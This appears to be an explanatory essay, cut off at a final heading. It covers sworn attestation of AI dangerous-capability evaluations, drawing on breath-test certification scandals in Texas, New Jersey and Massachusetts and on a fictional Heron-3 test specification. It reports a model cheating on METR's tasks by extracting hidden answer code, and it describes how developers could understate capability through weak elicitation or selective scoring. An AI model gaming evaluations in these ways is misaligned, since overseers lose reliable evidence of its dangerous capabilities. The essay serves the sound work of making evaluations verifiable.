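# Attesting that an AI dangerous-capability evaluation was run as specified

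## What the sworn statement claims, and why anyone would ask for one

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced models, often before release, and publish the results in a document called a model report or system card. The most important claim in it is often a short one, that the model scored below the level the company treats as dangerous. Officials, customers and the public did not see the test, so they have to take that claim largely on trust.

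One possible remedy is a sworn attestation, in which the person responsible for the test states, under oath or under penalty of perjury, that the test ran as its written specification required and that the score follows from the recorded results. The idea comes from breath-alcohol testing. Texas law lets a technical supervisor swear to a breath test by affidavit, a written statement under oath, instead of appearing in court.

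### Why the reader cannot see the test

AI companies still do much of the testing of their models in-house, as Business Standard reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outside evaluators also take part, but those who work under a non-disclosure agreement before release may need the company's approval to publish, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The same report says OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards.

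McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, that model reports frequently omit basic details of method. One of their examples is OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which gave results on ProtocolQA, a published benchmark whose questions OpenAI had changed from multiple choice to open-ended. They grant that such a change can improve a test, but outsiders can't follow the change unless the company documents it well.

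Some of the secrecy is justified, because a full account of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four widely used chatbots in spring 2026 and, in under 12 hours of testing, obtained information from each that could be used in an attack. MeriTalk reported in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) that the office withheld the prompts and methods it used to get past the safeguards. Readers of the office's report therefore have to take its testing on trust, as readers of a system card do, though here they are trusting a government body.

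The reasons for checking anyway include fraud and honest mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and note that several teams often share the work of an AI evaluation under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, predicts that many governments will want confidence that a model has undergone appropriate safety testing before they allow its deployment. Someone then has to vouch for the tests, because most people will never see them and perhaps should not.

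### The parts of a run

A company that wants to know whether a new model can break into computer systems first picks a checkpoint to test. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The company saves many checkpoints during training and may release a different one from the one it tested.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes testing hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a "flag" somewhere in a target computer system. A model's output varies between attempts, so evaluators have it try each task several times.

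The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, limits its budget and collects its output. Anthropic splits this into an evaluation harness, which runs the test from end to end, and an agent harness, which lets the model call tools and read the results. A fault in either can change the score, so a statement about a run has to cover both.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into bringing out what the model can do. They may rewrite the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, give it better tools or switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators didn't put enough effort into elicitation. The AI Security Institute admitted in the same early post that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a well-motivated attacker might achieve.

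A grader then marks each attempt as a success or failure. For a capture-the-flag task, a short program can check whether the model found the flag. Open-ended answers about biology are harder to grade, so the institute uses language models to apply a marking scheme written by experts, after calibrating the models against human experts' scores. Graders also differ in what they check. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent's transcript ends with the statement that a flight is booked, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

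Finally, someone turns the marks into a score and compares it with a threshold to make a decision. The choice of formula can change that decision. If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, the chance that three independent attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. With a danger threshold of 50%, the model is below it on the first formula and above it on the second. Anthropic recommends the at-least-one figure where a single success is enough, as it is for an attacker who can retry. Unless the company fixed the formula before the run, it can afterwards choose the one that makes the model look safer.

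### Four claims in one sentence

When a company writes that its model "scored below the danger threshold", a reader may take away any or all of the following:

1. The test ran as specified.
2. The score follows correctly from the recorded attempts.
3. The test measures the danger.
4. The model is safe enough to release.

Showing that a test ran as specified (conformance) takes quite different evidence from showing that its score is correct. Conformance is a question about past events, and good records can settle it. Without them, a test can depart from its specification without anyone noticing. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes evaluations that Anthropic ran with an outside partner in 2026, in which the prompt told the model that it had no internet access although the test machines were online. Nobody noticed the mismatch for about three months. If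 the output was saved, the score can be checked by rerunning the grader and the arithmetic on it.

A log of the run cannot show whether the test is valid, meaning whether it measures the danger. Anthropic said of its own work in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In a customer-service benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and solved the customer's problem better than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure. The run matched its specification and the score was computed correctly, yet the result understated the model's ability. In a test of hacking ability, the same kind of error would make a dangerous model look harmless. So would a specification that required only weak elicitation, even if the operators followed it faithfully.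 A test may also cover too few areas. The AI Security Institute found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much a model could help in the others.

Whether a model is safe to release also depends on who will have access to it, how well its safeguards hold and how much risk is tolerable. Alice Friend of Google told the New York City Council in October 2026 that the science is not yet rigorous enough to put precise probabilities on certain catastrophic risks, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). If that is right, nobody can responsibly swear that a model is safe.

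The attestation therefore covers only conformance and the correctness of the score. These are the easier questions, and swearing to the answers could give undue credibility to claims about the harder ones, such as whether the test was strong enough. A careless press release would be enough to cause this. But the harder questions depend on the easier ones. An expert who wants to argue that a test was too weak needs to know which checkpoint the company tested, with which tools, and how many attempts it made. McCaslin and colleagues drew a similar boundary for their standard, which addresses the quality of reporting but not the quality of the evaluations or of the conclusions about risk.

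### How it differs from other kinds of assurance

In a sworn attestation, a named person states facts about something that has already happened and can be prosecuted for knowingly lying. That risk gives them a personal reason to check the records before signing. The oath does not make them independent, and the supervisor who signs may well work for the company whose model is being tested.

An audit opinion is an outsider's professional judgement on whether an organisation's accounts or conduct meet stated criteria. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would have a third party report each year on whether a large AI developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, and the lead auditor would sign the report. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer had substantially complied, but they should not disagree about a fact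 such as which checkpoint was evaluated.

A certification declares that a product, person or organisation meets a standard, and others then rely on it without checking further. The AI Security Institute thought the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. "Certify" is also used more loosely for a company's declaration about itself, as in the rules Anthropic proposed in 2025, under which companies would "certify compliance" with their own safety frameworks.

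Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of what software and data a machine loaded. Unlike a sworn attestation, it isn't made by a person, so no one can commit perjury. It might help to show that a particular checkpoint was in memory, but the party running the machine may not be trustworthy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) counts deployers who subvert attestation or lie about which model they are running among the threats to any such scheme.

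### The Texas affidavit

The model for the sworn version is section 522.106 of the Texas Transportation Code, *Affidavit by Certified Breath Test Technical Supervisor*. It applies only to proceedings under chapter 522, which deals with commercial driver's licences. Under that chapter, a commercial driver whose breath shows an alcohol concentration of 0.04 or more faces disqualification. The Texas Legislature passed the section in 1995, and its published history lists no amendment since.

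The certified technical supervisor who maintains the breath test instruments and directs their use under the department's rules may submit an affidavit instead of testifying in person. In it, the supervisor may attest to the reliability of the instrument that took or analysed the breath specimen and the validity of the results. The affidavit must address the reliability of the instrument and the analytical results, and whether the programme was administered in compliance with state law. A certified copy is admissible only if the department serves a copy on the driver or the driver's attorney no later than the seventh day before the hearing begins.

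That wording does not require the supervisor to have watched the driver blow into the machine. The supervisor's authority to swear comes from being responsible for the instruments and how people use them. This makes the provision interesting for AI evaluations, where a run may involve thousands of attempts, too many for one person to watch. Technical supervisors also have professional standing. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Breath Alcohol Program* page describes them as qualified forensic scientists certified by the programme's Scientific Director. The driver gets the document in advance and has at least a week to look for problems with it.

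The analogy fails at the phrase "validity of the results". A breath instrument measures one physical quantity, and the department's analysts prepare and certify reference materials for checking it. No laboratory can supply a reference model with a certified amount of skill at making weapons. A supervisor of AI evaluations who copied the Texas wording would be swearing that the test measures the danger, which the records of a run cannot show. The supervisor has to swear to less, namely that the harness and grader gave the right result on inputs with known answers, and that the published score follows from what the model did.

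### Where things stand

As of late November 2026, no AI developer, evaluator or government institute appears to have published a sworn statement that a particular evaluation run matched its specification. One could still exist in a private contract or a regulator's files, or in public under another name.

The nearest thing to such a statement is testimony. At the New York City Council hearing in October, Speaker Julie Menin questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google under oath. She asked them to commit to holding back any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by a third party that the company had not chosen. The answers, as ABC Color reported them, were about policy. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said the company would not release models it did not consider safe, and pointed to its work with outside evaluators and with the US and UK governments. Nobody was asked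 to swear to a checkpoint, a date or a score. The federal government's plans were no more specific at first. When voluntary tests of models' hacking ability were settled in August, an official did not immediately explain how the White House would report the results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

No working example of sworn attestation for an evaluation run exists, but someone could build the practice from existing parts. Evaluation harnesses already record each step of an attempt. McCaslin and colleagues have a checklist that covers the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the grading process and the number of runs, and they recommend a statement from an independent third party where the details are too sensitive to publish. The form of the affidavit and the idea of an office whose holder can sign it come from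 Texas.

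## What sworn certificates proved, and hid, in breath-alcohol testing

A breath-alcohol instrument measures the alcohol in a driver's breath and prints the result in grams per 210 litres of breath. This unit makes the result comparable to the usual measure of blood alcohol. In most American states, a reading of 0.08 or more is enough to convict, however well the person was driving.

Neither the driver nor the judge can check a breath-alcohol reading, so they rely on certificates in which someone from the state's breath-testing programme states that the instrument was working. American courts have accepted these certificates for decades, but the practice failed badly in New Jersey and Massachusetts.

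### From a bottle of solution to a signed certificate

A technical supervisor calibrates an instrument by checking its readings on samples of known alcohol content. To make the samples, the supervisor pours a water-and-alcohol solution of known concentration into a simulator, a heated jar that gives off vapour in place of human breath. The amount of alcohol in the vapour depends on the solution's concentration and temperature, so both have to be right.

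The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Standard Operating Guidelines for Technical Supervisors* (2012) requires the supervisor to work through five reference solutions, from purified water (0.000) up to 0.400. Before each one, a thermometer must show that the solution is within 0.2 °C of 34 °C. The supervisor then runs twenty checks in a row and records the last fifteen, because the vapour needs the first five to settle. All fifteen readings of the water must be 0.000. For each alcohol solution, the average must fall within 0.003 or 3% (whichever is greater) of the best estimate of its strength. The readings for each alcohol solution must also agree with each other, with a standard deviation below 0.001, or below 0.002 for the strongest.

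A second supervisor reviews the worksheet against a checklist before anyone issues the certificate. The person who issues it can be someone who only observed, supervised or scientifically reviewed the calibration.

The tolerance is looser once the instrument is at a police station. Supervisors should change the reference solution there every month, and the instrument's reading of the new solution must be within 0.01 g/210 L of the predicted value. If the solution should read 0.080, anything from 0.070 to 0.090 passes. That range is wide for an instrument used to decide cases at 0.08, although a single check in the field can't be as precise as an average of fifteen in a laboratory.

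The supervisor also keeps four files. One holds the instrument's certificates, and another the analyses linking each reference solution to the national standards. The subject file holds a numbered printout of every driver's test. The maintenance file covers repairs, inspections and the thermometers, and it must be detailed enough for another supervisor to give an opinion in court on the instrument's history. The department accepts only the printout as evidence of a test. It warns that someone could alter or fabricate the electronic data, and that some invalid tests look valid in the database.

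### Why the supervisor need not defend the science

In *Kelly v. State* (1992), a case about DNA evidence, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that whoever offers scientific evidence must prove three things by clear and convincing evidence:

1. The underlying scientific theory is valid.
2. The technique that applies the theory is valid.
3. The technique was properly applied on the occasion in question.

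For a breath test, the theory is that alcohol in the breath reflects alcohol in the blood. The technique is the type of instrument and the approved way of using it. The third part concerns one instrument, one operator and one driver on a particular night.

Proving all three at every drunk-driving trial would take a lot of expert time. The Texas Legislature made breath-test results admissible by statute. In *Reynolds v. State* (2006), the Court of Criminal Appeals explained that, for the Kelly test, the legislature had already found the theory valid, and the technique valid as long as certified people used methods approved under the department's rules. The trial judge only has to decide whether they followed those rules on the occasion in question.

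This is why an affidavit under section 522.106 can be short and omit lung physiology. No court or legislature appears to have settled the first two parts for any dangerous-capability evaluation of an AI model, so an affidavit about such an evaluation would leave much more to prove.

### A skipped thermometer in New Jersey

New Jersey's courts had addressed similar questions, as the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018) recounts. In *Romano v. Kimmelman* (1984), the court accepted the older breathalyser as scientifically reliable, but the state still had to prove in each case that the instrument was in proper order and that a qualified operator gave the test correctly. *State v. Chun* (2008) then accepted a newer instrument, Draeger's Alcotest 7110. The parties in *Chun* fought over the science of breath testing and the instrument's source code. Nobody disputed the calibration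 procedure, and its written version never entered the record.

Thomas Brettell, who directed the state's Office of Forensic Sciences, wrote that procedure. A state police coordinator fills four simulators with solutions of different strengths, heats them for an hour and puts a digital thermometer into each. If any solution is outside 33.8 to 34.2 °C, the coordinator has to stop. Otherwise the coordinator feeds the instrument vapour from the 0.10 solution and gives the command "CALIBRATE", which makes the instrument adjust itself to read that vapour as 0.10. The coordinator then checks the calibration against the same solution, solutions of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16, and a fresh 0.10 solution from a different batch.

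The accuracy of every reading after the command depends on the temperature of that first solution, which gives off about 7% less alcohol for each degree it cools. If the solution is at 33 °C instead of 34, the instrument is calibrated to read weak vapour as 0.10, and it overstates drivers' readings by about 7% until the next calibration, which may be six months away. A driver whose true level was 0.075 would then get a reading of 0.080. (The court's example gives 0.082, which is more than a 7% error would produce.) A solution that is too warm makes the readings too low, which favours the driver.

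In September 2016 prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, one of the coordinators, with falsifying records. They alleged that in October 2015 he did not use the thermometer on three instruments but still certified that he had followed the procedure. Signers of the certificate acknowledge that they face punishment for any wilfully false statement. The charges were still pending when the court ruled.

The allegation concerned three instruments, but Dennis had calibrated others in five counties over seven years, and 20,667 people had given samples on them. Nobody could tell from the files which of those calibrations were sound, because coordinators recorded the thermometer's serial number but not the temperatures it showed. The records did not even show that anyone had put the thermometer in the liquid. Eileen Cassidy had pleaded guilty to drunk driving eleven days before Dennis was charged, based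 on a reading from an instrument he had calibrated. The state had to concede that it could not confirm whether he had checked the temperature during that calibration.

### Why the maker's own probes would not do

The state argued that the missing check made no difference, because two other probes measured the temperature during the calibration. One belonged to the coordinator and the other to the police station. Draeger had made both and tested them with thermometers traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that maintains the country's units of measurement.

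The New Jersey Supreme Court sent the question to Joseph Lisa, a retired appellate judge. He watched a coordinator carry out a full calibration in court, heard five experts and concluded that the probes were no substitute.

His reasoning relied partly on NIST's definition of traceability as a property of a measurement result, not of an instrument. The result must connect to a reference standard through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty. Nobody had worked out the uncertainty of the Draeger probes' readings, so the chain was broken at the last link, however good Draeger's own thermometers were. Stolz, the defence's expert, explained that uncertainty is normal in any measurement but becomes a problem when nobody knows how large it is.

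The probes could also fail in ways that Draeger's annual test would miss. A probe measures only electrical resistance, which the instrument converts to a temperature using a correction value that the coordinator types in. The correct value can drift between annual tests, and the coordinator can mistype it. Draeger tested the probes only at 34 °C, so a probe stuck at its resistance for that temperature would pass and keep indicating 34 °C in liquid of any temperature.

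The most troubling possibility was a mistake at Draeger, since the company made and calibrated both the simulators and the probes. If its technicians had calibrated both against a water bath they believed was at 34 °C but was really at 33 °C, the simulators would have heated to 33 °C while the probes showed 34 °C. Every solution would have given off vapour that was too weak by the same proportion, so a wrongly calibrated instrument would have passed all the later checks.

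Brettell thought Draeger made a great instrument, but he asked "what if there is a bias or an error in Draeger's laboratory?" He had therefore put another company's thermometer into the procedure, and it was the only temperature check that did not depend on Draeger.

### The state's reply, and the answer to it

The state's best argument was that the results were almost certainly accurate anyway. Brian Shaffer, a Draeger employee, counted ten things that would all have to be wrong by matching amounts for a bad calibration to escape notice: four simulators, two probes and four bottles of solution. Brettell himself compared that coincidence to the moon and all the planets lining up.

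The state laboratory tested samples from every batch of solution, and Lisa accepted that the bottles were right. He wrote that an undetected error would have been nearly unimaginable if it required four wrong bottles. But he found that a small error could go undetected with only three faults: a station simulator slightly out of range and two probes off by about the same amount. The later checks would catch a large error, but the state had not established how large it had to be. He thought the combination of faults uncommon but plausible, and with roughly 1,200 calibrations a year, he expected some bad ones to get through.

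He did not find that Cassidy's reading or most of the 20,667 people's readings were wrong, and he didn't need to, because the state had the burden of proof. The state's own experts agreed that skipping the thermometer reduced reliability, but the state had never measured by how much. A breath reading can also prove guilt by itself, and the defendant can't cross-examine the machine that produced it.

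The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously adopted his findings. It barred readings from any Alcotest calibrated without a traceable thermometer, vacated Cassidy's conviction (she had died by then), and told the state to notify everyone affected. It also recommended that coordinators start recording the temperatures.

The ruling complicates the Texas distinction between whether a technique is valid and whether it was properly applied. Lisa thought the skipped check raised a question about whether an accepted instrument was in working order. The court instead asked whether scientists generally accept the Alcotest as reliable when it is calibrated without the thermometer. On that approach, leaving out a required step makes it a different technique, which the earlier approval doesn't cover. A departure from the specification can therefore reopen the question of whether the technique is valid,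 even if that seemed settled.

### Finding the people affected

The state then had to work out whose results depended on Dennis's certificates, and did so badly. In 2018 prosecutors wanted to sentence a driver, Thomas Zingis, as a repeat offender because of a 2012 conviction. He objected that they had not ruled out that Dennis had calibrated the instrument used in the earlier case. They replied that his first conviction came from a county Dennis's conduct had not affected, and that Zingis had never received a notice.

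Two courts accepted this. An appeal court did not, because nothing in the record showed how the Attorney General had compiled the list of people to notify. A retired judge then investigated for the New Jersey Supreme Court in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024). He found that the state had neither identified everyone asked for a sample on an instrument Dennis had calibrated nor notified everyone entitled to a notice, so the lack of a letter proved nothing.

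The court ordered the state to publish a repository of Dennis's calibrations and a redacted spreadsheet of 236,664 breath-test records. If a driver has an earlier conviction from between November 2008 and April 2016, the prosecutor must now find the driver's breath test in the spreadsheet and look up the instrument's serial number in the repository. If it matches a Dennis calibration and the test produced a usable reading, the driver can challenge the old conviction in the court that issued it.

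This search is simple, but New Jersey had no dependable public way to do it until almost nine years after the checks Dennis allegedly skipped. A certificate is much easier to withdraw if the programme has kept an index of the results that depend on it.

### Massachusetts: no procedure, then missing worksheets

In Massachusetts, the trouble began with the lack of any written procedure. According to *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), a decision of the state's Supreme Judicial Court, the state police Office of Alcohol Testing had a supervising scientist and three others, who certified the state's breath instruments each year. They introduced a new instrument, the Draeger Alcotest 9510, in June 2011. Until September 2014, they worked from worksheets with checkboxes and learned to calibrate the instruments by what a judge later called "word of mouth around the lab".

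Courts had little occasion to notice what the certificates hid, because a statute made breath results admissible and judges in practice admitted them without question. The office sent its certification records to court with an affidavit from the keeper of records, so the scientists did not have to testify. The state's highest court did not allow defendants to challenge the reliability of the newer instruments until 2015.

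About 600 of those challenges became a single case, *Commonwealth v. Ananias*. In February 2017, after ten days of expert evidence, the trial judge found that the Alcotest 9510 could produce reliable results, but that the office's way of certifying it before mid-September 2014 was not reliable because the office had no written protocol. He presumed that readings from that period were unreliable, but let prosecutors try to prove that a particular instrument had been calibrated properly. He presumed that later readings were reliable.

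Before that hearing, the judge had ordered the office to hand over all its certification worksheets for the instrument. The office produced 1,976 and said the set was complete. Eleven of these were incomplete and showed a failed calibration. The parties later agreed that the office had intentionally withheld another 432, all of which recorded failures. The omission became known in August 2017, when a judge in an individual case found that the office had not disclosed failed worksheets for the instrument in that case, and a public records request produced far more worksheets than the defendants had received.

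About one in 180 of the worksheets the judge saw recorded a failure. With the withheld worksheets included, 443 of 2,408 did, or nearly one in five.

Melissa O'Meara, the supervising scientist, regarded failed worksheets as "data not reported" and pointed out that drivers had been tested only on instruments that had gone on to pass. Her argument has some merit, and the court did not find that the passing certificates were false. But before September 2014, the office would set a failed instrument aside, try again later, and send it to the manufacturer only if it failed a second time. A pass on the second attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first, and a defendant can't make that point without knowing about the first attempt. The parties agreed that the withheld worksheets were exculpatory, meaning they could have helped the defence. The Texas Department of Public Safety requires supervisors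 to keep the records of an abandoned calibration and write down why it failed.

The concealment hurt Massachusetts more than the missing procedure had. The trial judge extended the presumption against the readings until the office had reformed its disclosure practices and credibly applied for accreditation, which took until April 2019. The exclusion covered more than four years of readings taken under a written procedure that the judge had at first accepted.

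The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court went further in 2023. It held that the affected defendants, about 27,000 people, no longer had to prove serious government misconduct in their own cases to undo a conviction. They still had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known of the misconduct. The court refused to dismiss every case, because prosecutors can also prove drunk driving with a police officer's observations or a roadside sobriety test.

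Lindsay Hallinan's reading was 0.23, nearly three times the limit, so an error of a few per cent would not have brought it under. The court still held that she could withdraw her plea, because her lawyer had relied on the reading when advising her to accept a conviction and would otherwise have told her to go to trial. Courts decide what evidence the state may use to convict someone, and they can exclude a reading that is probably right. A regulator using the result of an AI evaluation might reasonably accept less certainty.

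### Four different failures

The threat of a perjury charge addresses only one of the four things that went wrong, or could have gone wrong, in these cases.

If the allegation against Dennis is true, he knew what the procedure required and signed a false statement anyway. The threat of punishment did not stop him, and no one could have caught him from the file because it contained no temperatures. A blank for each reading would at least have forced him to take the measurement or invent a number.

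By contrast, a Massachusetts scientist who certified an instrument in 2012 had no written procedure to depart from, and so could complete every box on the worksheet and sign in good faith. Prosecuting people for lying does not solve this problem, so someone has to ask for the procedure and its date before relying on the signature.

New Jersey's thermometer provided a temperature reference independent of Draeger's probes. If the state had relied on the probes alone, as it argued it safely could, a coordinator could have followed every step, signed truthfully and put a miscalibrated instrument back into service. More care would not have helped, because every device available for checking the temperature could have had the same error. An AI developer that tests its evaluation software only with tools built on the same code runs a similar risk.

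The certificates may all have been true, but the file behind them was incomplete because worksheets had been withheld. Someone who checked the certificates one at a time would have found nothing wrong. To notice that records are missing, a reader needs a list of every attempt, numbered at the time, so that a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering. Without such a list, a company could run a dangerous-capability evaluation five times, discard four results and truthfully swear to the fifth.

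## Fixing the specification before the run

The specification is a dated document that fixes which model the developer will test, on what tasks, under what settings and with what scoring. An AI developer that starts a dangerous-capability evaluation without one is in the same position as the Massachusetts scientists who had no written procedure. It could later describe whatever it did as the plan, so a sworn statement that the evaluation ran "as specified" would be worthless because it would be true of any run.

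Readers can learn the settings from a description written after the run, but not whether the testers chose them before or after seeing the scores. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, included such a description in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, as an appendix headed "Evaluation Setup".

### One set of attempts, three results

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

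METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had tested on the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
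|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The model did the same things in all three rows. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Long tasks were already scarce, since only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, as the technology site The Decoder pointed out.

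None of these treatments is obviously right. Stealing the answer doesn't show whether a model can solve the task. In a test of hacking ability, breaking into the evaluation software might even be the skill the testers are looking for.

METR published the alternatives beside its standard result and considered none of them robust. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. A company with no standard rule and a reason to want a low number could have published only the 11.3-hour figure, and its supervisor could then have truthfully sworn that it followed from the records. Fixing the rule in advance removes that choice, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

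### A specification for an invented test

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether its new model, Heron-3, can break into computer systems. Heron-3 is fictional, and so is every figure in its specification:

| Field | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Document | Version 1.0, dated 3 March, before the run |
| Checkpoint | Heron-3, step 48,000, with its full hash |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Serving | Developer's own servers, 16-bit weights |
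| Tasks | 40 capture-the-flag tasks, version 2.1.0 |
| Tools and network | Command line and Python; no internet; prompt to match |
| Prompts | Prompt file, version 1.4 |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Token budget | 2 million per attempt |
| Attempts | 10 per task, 400 in total |
| Grader | Flag-checking program, version 1.3 |
| Score | Successes divided by 400 |
| Threshold | 20%, which the model reaches with 80 successes |
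| Forbidden shortcuts | Count as failures; publish how many |
| Exclusions | Only machine failures that the harness logs; rerun each one |
| Tolerances | None for the hash and versions; no more than 8 reruns |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. The hash specifies one checkpoint to test, whereas the name "Heron-3" might cover dozens. An outside evaluator can't always check the hash. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, a connection to a model running on someone else's servers. An evaluator with only API access has no file to hash.

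A refusal usually scores as a failure, so a very capable model can score low with its safeguards on. Evaluators should document whether safeguards are on and justify the choice, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance that institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed in July 2026. The guidance also warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A provider may limit how much text the model can take in at once, or use quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. So the developer could record the right hash for Heron-3 and still test a weaker copy.

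Evaluators also revise their tasks as they find bugs, so the task set needs a version number. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. When the researchers used only tasks they had checked, nearly all the AI agents scored better at predicting their own success, although the agents had not changed.

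Internet access lets a model look up answers, though a real attacker would have it too. The entry for Heron-3 covers both the prompt and the machines because in cases like Anthropic's, the prompt described machines as offline when they were not.

The Princeton researchers found that an agent may fail, or act differently, when someone rephrases a request without changing its meaning. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. Prompts are easy to change without much thought. The registered plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what models leave out of medical advice, had no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), but the actual run used "You are a helpful AI assistant."

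Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. Higher settings generally improve results but cost more. The token budget caps the text that the model can process in an attempt (a token is a word or part of one), and a tight cap can end an attempt that was about to succeed. A developer that wants a reassuringly low score could get one by setting both low.

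The specification needs to fix both the number of attempts and the scoring formula, because the score depends on both. If Heron-3 has a 10% chance of success on every attempt, it should succeed about 40 times in 400, for a score of 10%, or half the threshold. If the developer instead counted a task as solved whenever any of its ten attempts succeeded, the model would solve about 65% of the tasks (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With only one attempt per task, this formula would also give 10%. An expert might well object that the formula in the table is too lenient for a test of what attackers could do, and the specification doesn't settle that argument.

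Fixing the number of attempts also stops the developer from ending the run as soon as the score looks good. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a set of studies that an AI agent carried out under the author's direction, addressed this by registering a budget and a stopping rule before the first model call in nearly every study that used a model.

The grader's version matters because a stricter grader gives the same output a lower score. If the grader is itself a language model, its provider may update it during a run. Calibration records have to show separately whether the grader is accurate.

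The rules for excluding attempts can decide a close result. Suppose Heron-3 succeeds in 76 of 400 attempts, and 24 of the others end because a server crashes. If the developer counts the crashes as failures, the score is 76/400, or 19%, which is below the threshold. If it excludes them, the score is 76/376, or 20.2%, which is above. The specification instead requires the developer to rerun crashed attempts, but it allows only eight reruns, so this run could not conform.

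The same problem came up in *IatroBench*. The registered plan excluded empty outputs and averaged the scores within each scenario. Under that plan, five of the six models showed the first predicted effect and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). The main analysis scored GPT-5.2's empty outputs and treated each response separately. Readers can compare the two analyses only because *IatroBench* had a registered plan and disclosed the changes.

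Forbidden shortcuts are easier to handle for Heron-3 than they were for METR, because the score is a simple proportion. If the model has 70 ordinary successes and takes 15 shortcuts to a flag, the score is 17.5%. A reader who knows the number of shortcuts can calculate that counting them as successes would raise the score to 21.3%, above the threshold.

Tolerances determine what counts as a match, as the permitted temperature range did for New Jersey's coordinators. Without them, the supervisor of an AI evaluation would have to either refuse to sign because of a trivial difference or decide afterwards which differences were trivial. A file's hash needs no tolerance because it must match exactly. Model output shouldn't have to be identical between runs. The International Network notes that it varies even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove the randomness from a model's choice of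 words. Two runs of Heron-3 could therefore both match the specification and get different scores.

### Specifying a process of trial and error

Elicitation is harder to specify because evaluators can't know in advance which prompts and tools will get the best performance from a new model. They have to try something, look at the results and try again. If they do this on the tasks that will produce the final score, they are choosing their settings knowing how those settings affect the score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

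Its remedy is to divide the tasks into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour by hand on perhaps two to five tasks. They use a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, to compare prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30% are for the final evaluation, and nobody looks at them until the tuning is finished. To get 40 final tasks in these proportions, Heron-3's developer could start with 160, explore with 4 and tune with 116.

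These percentages are a rule of thumb. The absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters, so an evaluator with thousands of items does not need to use three-quarters of them for tuning. The guidance excludes tests of AI agents, such as Heron-3's, although it says many of its practices apply to them. The AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's members will give particular attention to agents in further guidance.

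Evaluators usually keep the final test items separate from those used for tuning to prevent overfitting, where settings suit the test items so well that the score overstates the model's general ability. A company testing for dangerous capabilities may instead be tempted to understate them. If it could see the final scores during tuning, it could pick the prompt that made the model look weakest. Separate sets make this harder, but they don't ensure that the company tunes the settings properly.

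The developer can write a short tuning plan to deal with that. Heron-3's plan might give two engineers ten working days and require them to keep whichever settings score highest on the tuning set. They would log every setting they tried and its result. Once they finish, the developer copies the chosen settings into the specification, dates it and opens the final set. Tuning therefore ends before the run that the supervisor will swear to, and an expert can check the log for signs of a half-hearted effort.

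### Registering the plan

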